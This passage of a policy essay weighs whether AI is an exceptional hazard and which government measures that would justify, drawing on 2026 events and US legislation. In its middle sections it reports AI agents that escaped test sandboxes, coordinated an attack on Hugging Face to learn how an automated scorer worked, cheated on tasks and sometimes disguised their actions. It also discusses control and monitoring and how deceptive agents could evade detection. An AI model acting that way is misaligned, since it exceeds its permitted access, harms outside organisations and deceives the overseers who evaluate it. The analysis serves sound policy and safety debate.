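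Economic data from 2026 still support Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Jobs and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

A slow spread of AI through the economy protects people only from harms that depend on that spread. One critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The scenario that worries the AI Futures Project requires early adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar point about deliberate misuse. Their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government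 Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), notes that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, even though they are good evidence about jobs.

### Does AI speed up its own development?

The AI Futures Project thinks the most important disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. According to Thompson, Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of reaching this point by 2028 at 60 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because they see the main obstacles as outside the AI. A better design does not make a drug trial finish sooner or get a hospital to share its records. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, but in 2025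 they thought the field was nowhere close to it.

In 2026, AI that can build itself looked closer than it had a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On average, Claude made it three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

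In these tests people had already chosen the goal. Choosing goals is harder, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much that matters. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose AI does 90 percent of AI research 50 times faster than people can. The research as a whole then goes about 8.5 times faster. However fast AI became, the total speedup could not exceed ten times while people did the other 10 percent at their old speed. If AI took over 99 percent of the work, the limit would be 100 times.

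The dispute is largely about the last few percent of the work. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but it still falls well short of a good researcher's better decisions.

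In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

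AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit the same pattern. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. People posed the problems but in most cases contributed little else.

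Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, and that forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests would not be among them. They argued that trained people already come close to the best possible performance at these two tasks, because chance accounts for much of what remains. The AI Futures Project replied that the best human performance has never been a reliable ceiling. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters, but teams of carefully selected amateurs later beat them.

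The mathematical results support the AI Futures Project's general point but do not refute the two specific predictions. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a model can try many ideas quickly. Nobody can check a new drug or an economic policy that way. Since April 2025, the evidence on AI research has shifted towards the AI Futures Project's view, but the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply to much of what happens outside the laboratory.

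### Can people control an AI they do not trust?

Many researchers hope to make AI safe through alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on control instead. An operator can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor its actions, make those actions reversible and stop it automatically when something looks wrong. They prefer control for two reasons. First, a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for advertising or for fraud. Second, control does not require anyone to solve alignment, and they think control is not particularly hard.

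They also expect companies to try out AI on less important tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are that careful. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, then released it again, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

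The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because it gives people time to find something better. But it does not expect control to work on a much more capable system. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs good passwords but also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy, which passwords cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will also have AI to help them, and that developers can examine the inside of a model, which an agency cannot do with a spy.

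### What happened in the 2026 tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and each should have worked in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They describe what happened instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

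About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble began because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, so agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

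Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it would help other agents. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent disguised some of its actions. The trials were small, and wherever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

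The investigators had far too much material to read, so their findings rely heavily on analysis by an AI model, which was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not be sure they would have caught any.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in each incident a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the tests connected.

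Besides this mistake, Anthropic blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a September assessment that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case that a wrongly configured test cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access during a test, and the model took a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

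### Warning shots or signs of lost control?

On the more hopeful reading, these incidents resemble what happened with air bags. The known damage was small, and the companies published what went wrong and found ways to make it rarer. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, moved 150 engineers to security work and then resumed testing under new rules. Most of these measures are of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and none required a breakthrough in alignment.

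A more worrying reading of the OpenAI incident is that it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends on AI doing harm when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it. These models did harm during testing, when developers are supposed to discover such problems safely. About 5 percent of the agents were copies of a model that the public can also use, so passing the tests for release had not ruled out this behaviour once some safeguards were off.

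The feedback was also slower than it should have been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, and later called the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but added that it "might be the last one we get".

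Even a 100-fold improvement may not be enough at scale. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would try to break into an outside system, and new safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. A company that runs ten million agents a day would still have 100 attempts a day. OpenAI also points out in its report that the persistence that makes an agent useful can make its misbehaviour worse. A developer therefore cannot train away persistence without making the agent less useful.

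Both readings fit the facts so far, because the incidents met most of the conditions for ordinary correction. The loss was bounded, and there was time to react. Visibility is the weak point, since investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and pages of written reasoning and were not trying to hide from people. An agent with the same disregard for its instructions that took care to deceive its developers might leave no such record. So although the incidents show that developers can correct current failures, developers may not notice future ones.

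### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about safety. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's summary, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it has emergent capabilities, which even its developers did not plan or foresee. For example, training a model to write better software may also make it better at hacking. Thompson thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules, including limits on what companies may sell.

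Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the history of software security. For years programmers have had automatic tools that find flaws far faster than people can. Anyone, including criminals, could download them for free, but they helped defenders more because defenders know their own systems better and can search them first. Even so, for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids that have few security staff.

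Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone repairs it. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a few weeks, and that the main difficulty is now fixing them fast enough. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and can repair 300. After a year, 8,400 known flaws remain unrepaired, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one. How long defenders have depends on how soon attackers get such a model. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

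The AI Futures Project adds that the comparison between attackers and defenders assumes the defenders can trust their own AI. If the systems on both sides are misaligned, stronger defensive AI doesn't protect anyone. In the worst version of the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems meant to defend against each other make a deal instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons, because instructions are already online and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting the same tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of the AI group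 and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

This result is good evidence that practical skill was a barrier in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to more than double. They also studied novices rather than trained biologists, and the models are now more than a year old.

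Defenders have fewer advantages in biology than in computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but it takes months to develop, make and deliver a vaccine. AI could therefore favour defenders in one field and attackers in another, and an average across the two would be of little use to a government.

### Can a risk be too speculative to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2 percent chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032, but only because they did not yet know its exact path, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, so more observation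 would not remove it.

They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on this speculative risk, and they prefer policies that would help whether or not it is real. They do not say that governments should ignore such risks.

The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent. It argues that unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also determine the risk of nuclear war, and that there is no reliable estimate of that risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. The group also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

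Its main argument comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" saw cases rising exponentially in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so quickly and that such forecasts relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries. The growthers were right, and governments that waited for proof lost weeks when action would have helped most.

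One well-chosen case cannot show that growthers are usually right, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. The evidence in the two cases also differs. By March 2020 doctors knew that the virus killed people, and the only question was how far it would spread. Researchers have measured how quickly AI is improving, and the 2026 incidents show that agents can knowingly act against their instructions. But nobody has seen an AI system keep power while people seriously tried to take it away.

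The Covid-19 example does show why we cannot assume that a speculative risk is safe to leave until later. Suppose an asteroid has a 2 percent chance of hitting a city of one million people. The true chance is either zero or 100 percent, and better measurements will show which. Until then, the expected loss is 20,000 deaths, which is enough to justify planning an evacuation. Research may rule out a speculative risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction helps in deciding what to study, but not whether to prepare in the meantime. That depends on how soon the answer will come and whether there will still be time to act on it.

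The two sides also differ over dangers that may be decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in planning now for whatever follows the advanced AI they describe, and compare it to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that people often regret not starting sooner, as with antibiotic resistance. But much of the benefit of starting early depends on knowing what to prepare for. Doctors already understood decades ago how resistance develops, so they could have prescribed fewer antibiotics then. There is no comparable agreement about how a superintelligence would behave.

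### Scoring present models and a superintelligence

Much of this dispute comes from the two sides judging different kinds of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind AI that people can still control, and the AI Futures Project has in mind superintelligence. The table scores the two separately on severity, reversibility, speed, spread and uncertainty. The scores are rough judgements, and those for superintelligence assume that someone builds one and fails to align it.

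| | Present AI models | A misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Limited so far; possibly very high if a model helped someone make a pathogen | Up to human extinction |
| Reversibility | High while the developer runs the model; low once anyone can download it | None if it could prevent people from shutting it down |
| Speed | Hours to days, sometimes faster than staff notice | Unknown, possibly too fast for any response |
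| Spread | Wide, because every copy has the same flaws | Global |
| Uncertainty | Moderate for accidents, high for deliberate misuse | Very high, including whether anyone can build it |

For most accidents, present models look like an ordinary innovation risk. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, people can notice, sue and demand a better version. Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. A developer can shut off a model on its own computers within minutes, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If such a model could reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it would be an exceptional hazard, regardless of its other uses. The novice trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 could not do this, but there is no equally good evidence about the best models of late 2026. Under the WBGU criteria, present models therefore belong in the intermediate area,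 mainly because the worst case is so uncertain.

A misaligned superintelligence would be exceptional on every row, though partly by definition. Its scores for severity and reversibility carry little weight unless there is a plausible path to such a catastrophe, since anyone can imagine a machine that kills everybody. Evidence from 2026 makes some steps on that path more plausible than they were when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. AI now does a large share of AI research, and hundreds of agents have cooperated on something they recognised as wrong. Other steps remain unproven, including whether AI can take over choosing research goals and withstand a determined attempt to shut it down.

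A new model might also move from the first column towards the second without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, but this trend doesn't show when control would become difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that people may not be able to tell whether they have built human-level AI, even afterwards. They argue this to criticize vague predictions, but it is also a problem for anyone who plans to wait until the danger is clear before acting.

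## What measures does an exceptional hazard justify, and at what cost?

Governments that want to act before the danger from AI is clear have many options, from asking companies to report accidents to stopping them from developing AI at all. These measures differ greatly in what they cost, whom they restrict and how easily officials could abuse them, so calling a technology an exceptional hazard does not settle which measure is right.

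### What makes a measure extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, gives three factors that make a government measure "extraordinary":

- It acts on anticipated harm, before anyone has suffered or demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on which models a company may release, for example, burdens the company and its honest customers as well as the criminals who would misuse the model.
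- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but it needs a stronger justification for each one it has. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but consider it harder to justify when a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.

The first factor applies to most ex ante controls, including the licensing of nuclear reactors, so it cannot count heavily against a measure if the hazard is exceptional. The second depends on how the harm would happen. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the developer was directly responsible, so restricting the developer would not be extraordinary in this respect. The third factor concerns how a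 government adopts a measure, and a legislature can remove this factor by passing a law.

The table applies the three factors to six measures. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. The other scores are rough judgements.

| Measure | Acts on anticipated harm? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
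|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No, it follows an incident | Very little | No, if a statute requires it |
| External audits | Partly | Little, since developers pay | No, if a statute requires them |
| Testing before release | Yes | Somewhat, since honest users wait | No, if it is voluntary or a statute requires it |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes, including buyers who mean no harm | Partly, since officials use broad existing powers |
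| Licensing | Yes | Yes, since every covered developer needs permission | Only if officials impose it without a new law |
| A halt to development | Yes | Yes, including everyone who would have benefited | Only if officials impose it without a new law |

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy support incident reports and audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though US and international politics have moved away from strict regulation. These measures can reveal a danger but do not stop a company from going ahead.

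Safety measures are weaker when nobody can enforce them. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. But this agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

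### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Most measures at the bottom of the table are forms of nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a dangerous capability. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. They argue that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which made nuclear nonproliferation enforceable, though at enormous cost. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. Nonproliferation is also brittle, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

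The early internet is their main example of resilience. Programs called worms spread from computer to computer and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, making browsers and operating systems safer, and distributing fixes faster. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. The companies' improvements worked against any attacker, whatever tools they used.

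For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen orders more carefully, that governments should track dangerous materials, and that trusted experts should try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in these defences. These measures would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

Resilience has costs too, although they fall more on taxpayers, hospitals and software companies than on AI developers. It also requires many organisations to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this. That helps explain why restrictions look attractive, since a president can order one company to stop within a day but cannot repair the computers of every school and power company that way.

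Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to escalate. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, controlling the leading companies will not keep a capability rare for long. Officials determined to keep it rare would have to restrict open-weight models next, and later perhaps the publication of research. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say how far they would go, such as whether they would require approval for each new model or stop researchers from moving abroad.

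### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Narayanan and Kapoor cite limits on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as an example of a restriction that governments later reversed. In the 1990s the US government worried that encryption would let criminals hide from the police. It limited exports of encryption software and proposed that products include a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation under an arms export law into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm.

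Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed these restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking, shopping and much else. Keeping strict controls would therefore have been very costly.

Lawmakers can also narrow a restriction before it takes effect. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

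The encryption case is good evidence that officials can underestimate the benefits of a technology and that controls on software are hard to enforce. It is weaker evidence about exceptional hazards. Encryption makes some crimes harder to investigate, but each of those crimes does limited damage, and nobody had a plausible account of how encryption could kill millions of people. Under the criteria for distinguishing exceptional hazards from ordinary innovation risks, encryption was an ordinary risk that the government treated as an exceptional hazard.

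### Where resilience runs out

Resilience depends on surviving the first failures. Computer worms did expensive damage, but the internet recovered and engineers learned from each attack. If the first serious failure killed most people or permanently took control away from them, nobody could use the lesson. Preventive measures such as better screening of DNA orders could still make some disasters less likely, but measures that rely on recovering and adapting would be useless.

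A misaligned AI system poses a further problem because many of the defences against it would themselves rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, but if all of them used the same misaligned model, their defences could fail together. Having many separate institutions also makes a society less resilient if they all take advice from the same source. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and it expects a superintelligence to be able to influence the officials who regulate its developer.

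A short delay can be useful even if rivals will catch up. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and engineers can repair 2,000 a month. If attackers get a similar model at once, they can exploit any of the 10,000. If they get it five months later and the engineers have had access from the start, the engineers can repair every flaw in time. The same lead would be useful again with the next model, even though no capability stayed secret for long.

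Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They think that testing before release could favour defenders by giving them time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They object to relying on the delay without using it to prepare. Nonproliferation and resilience are therefore partly complementary, since a delay is more useful to a society that is repairing its software.

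For a misaligned system, the timing of a restriction matters as much as its length. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. A delay also does little good unless researchers use it to learn how to control such systems.

### How the US government drew the line in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order combined some resilience with a mild form of nonproliferation. Federal agencies had to strengthen their own computer security and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could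 give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The National Security Agency was to decide which models the order covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order might therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

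The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a problem. It adds that the order relied on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that governments neglect resilience even when they endorse it.

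Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic shut off both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company called the directive a possible "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out the process.

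On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 returned by 1 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had reassessed the "diversion risks" and no longer required a licence to export the models. A week later the administration reportedly approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

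### Was this a licensing system?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework became voluntary in name only. Although no single step created a licensing system, he argues, once the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, the next had a strong reason to treat a request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. Even the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), which praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, warned on the day of signing that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favored established companies.

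The argument is persuasive for the companies the government dealt with directly. OpenAI changed its launch plans and waited for approval, as it would have under a licensing law. But two cases in one month do not show how the government treats every advanced model, and outsiders cannot check, because the framework is secret. The administration finished it in early August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

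The June action against Anthropic involved all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's factors. The Commerce Department acted on harm that might happen, it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system through the order without existing authority from Congress. The Commerce Department instead used general export powers, much as officials had done with encryption 30 years earlier.

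Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of rules. Without them, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The administration was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which made it harder to tell a safety decision from a punishment.

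Security justifies some secrecy, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

### Three bills in Congress

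Congress could write these powers into law. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | What triggers control | How it would work | Status |
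|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A model that officials find dangerous | Independent organisations assess models; no binding federal safety standards | Sponsored by Rep. Lori Trahan; no formal Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model | Independent organisations assess models; developers need approval first | Sponsored by Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

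The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. It would restrict developers about as severely, but the restriction would be less extraordinary on the third factor because Congress would have debated it and courts could interpret it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger that worries the AI Futures Project. Under it, regulators could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight", which would let them ban fully automated AI research. Its sponsors emphasise civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

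The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold in that time.

A fourth proposal, a bipartisan bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The wording of the trigger matters because capability relates to hazard, not risk. A tightly controlled model may be just as capable as one that anyone can download, so a trigger based only on capability could lead officials to shut down the safer of two systems.

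### Could exceptional powers spread to ordinary technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology with both good and bad uses. Their broadest worry is that governments that respond to each one with exceptional powers may end up with permanent control over what people can build, publish and research.

History gives some support to this worry. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance, and the public accepted it. But officials abandoned the encryption controls, and the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA once experiments showed that most of the work was safe. Exceptional powers can therefore be scaled back, especially if someone has a duty to review new evidence.

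A broad legal principle could cover more hazards than a narrow statute. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is part of international law and that the human right to life obliges states to regulate AI's possible threat to human existence. Their reasoning would apply to any technology that posed a comparable threat, even if scientists could not agree on its probability. Such a duty would make it harder for governments to ignore a warning, but they could fulfil it with anything from safety research to a ban, so they would also need narrower rules.

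American courts would limit some measures. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. They think classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it, and that restricting the open release of models would be one too. US courts rarely allow prior restraints. A law that limited dangerous experiments would probably be easier to defend than one that stopped researchers from publishing their ideas.

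### Safeguards against overreach

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, has the most detailed set of safeguards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that it took only seven weeks to get from a discussion draft to a bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and several rules would limit this power:

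- Expiry: a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90.
- Scheduled review: the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding, and would have to report to Congress twice a year.
- Relaxation on evidence: each order would state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger had passed.
- Judicial oversight: the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

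Conner would add mandatory disclosure and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn a restriction.

Expiry dates put the burden on officials to keep showing that a restriction is necessary. This protects developers from restrictions that were prompted by a false alarm and stay in force because no one reviews them. But a restriction on a real danger could lapse because officials were busy or under political pressure. Renewals can also become routine, so requiring a fresh finding works only if judges are willing to examine the evidence.

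The July bill would also have made these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule seems designed to prevent a repeat of June, but an official could get around it by giving a different reason. Lutnick, for instance, spoke of diversion risks rather than catastrophe when he lifted the export controls. A stronger version would cover any order that withdraws a model from the public, whatever reason officials give.

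### A tiered rule in practice

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also shows how a law can concentrate on a few developers. Its duties are tiered, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Everyone who has not started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or started training such a model | Report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
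| Large developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Pay a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

A start-up that trains a small model to detect sepsis would have no duties under this rule, though medical regulators and courts could still act if the model harmed patients. Suppose instead that a developer with $8 billion in revenue has spent $15 billion, and its independent assessors discover that a new model can shut down a power grid without human help. If they conclude that a catastrophe is imminent, they have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days and then, after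 a written finding, for another 90. Any suspension beyond those 135 days would require a fresh finding.

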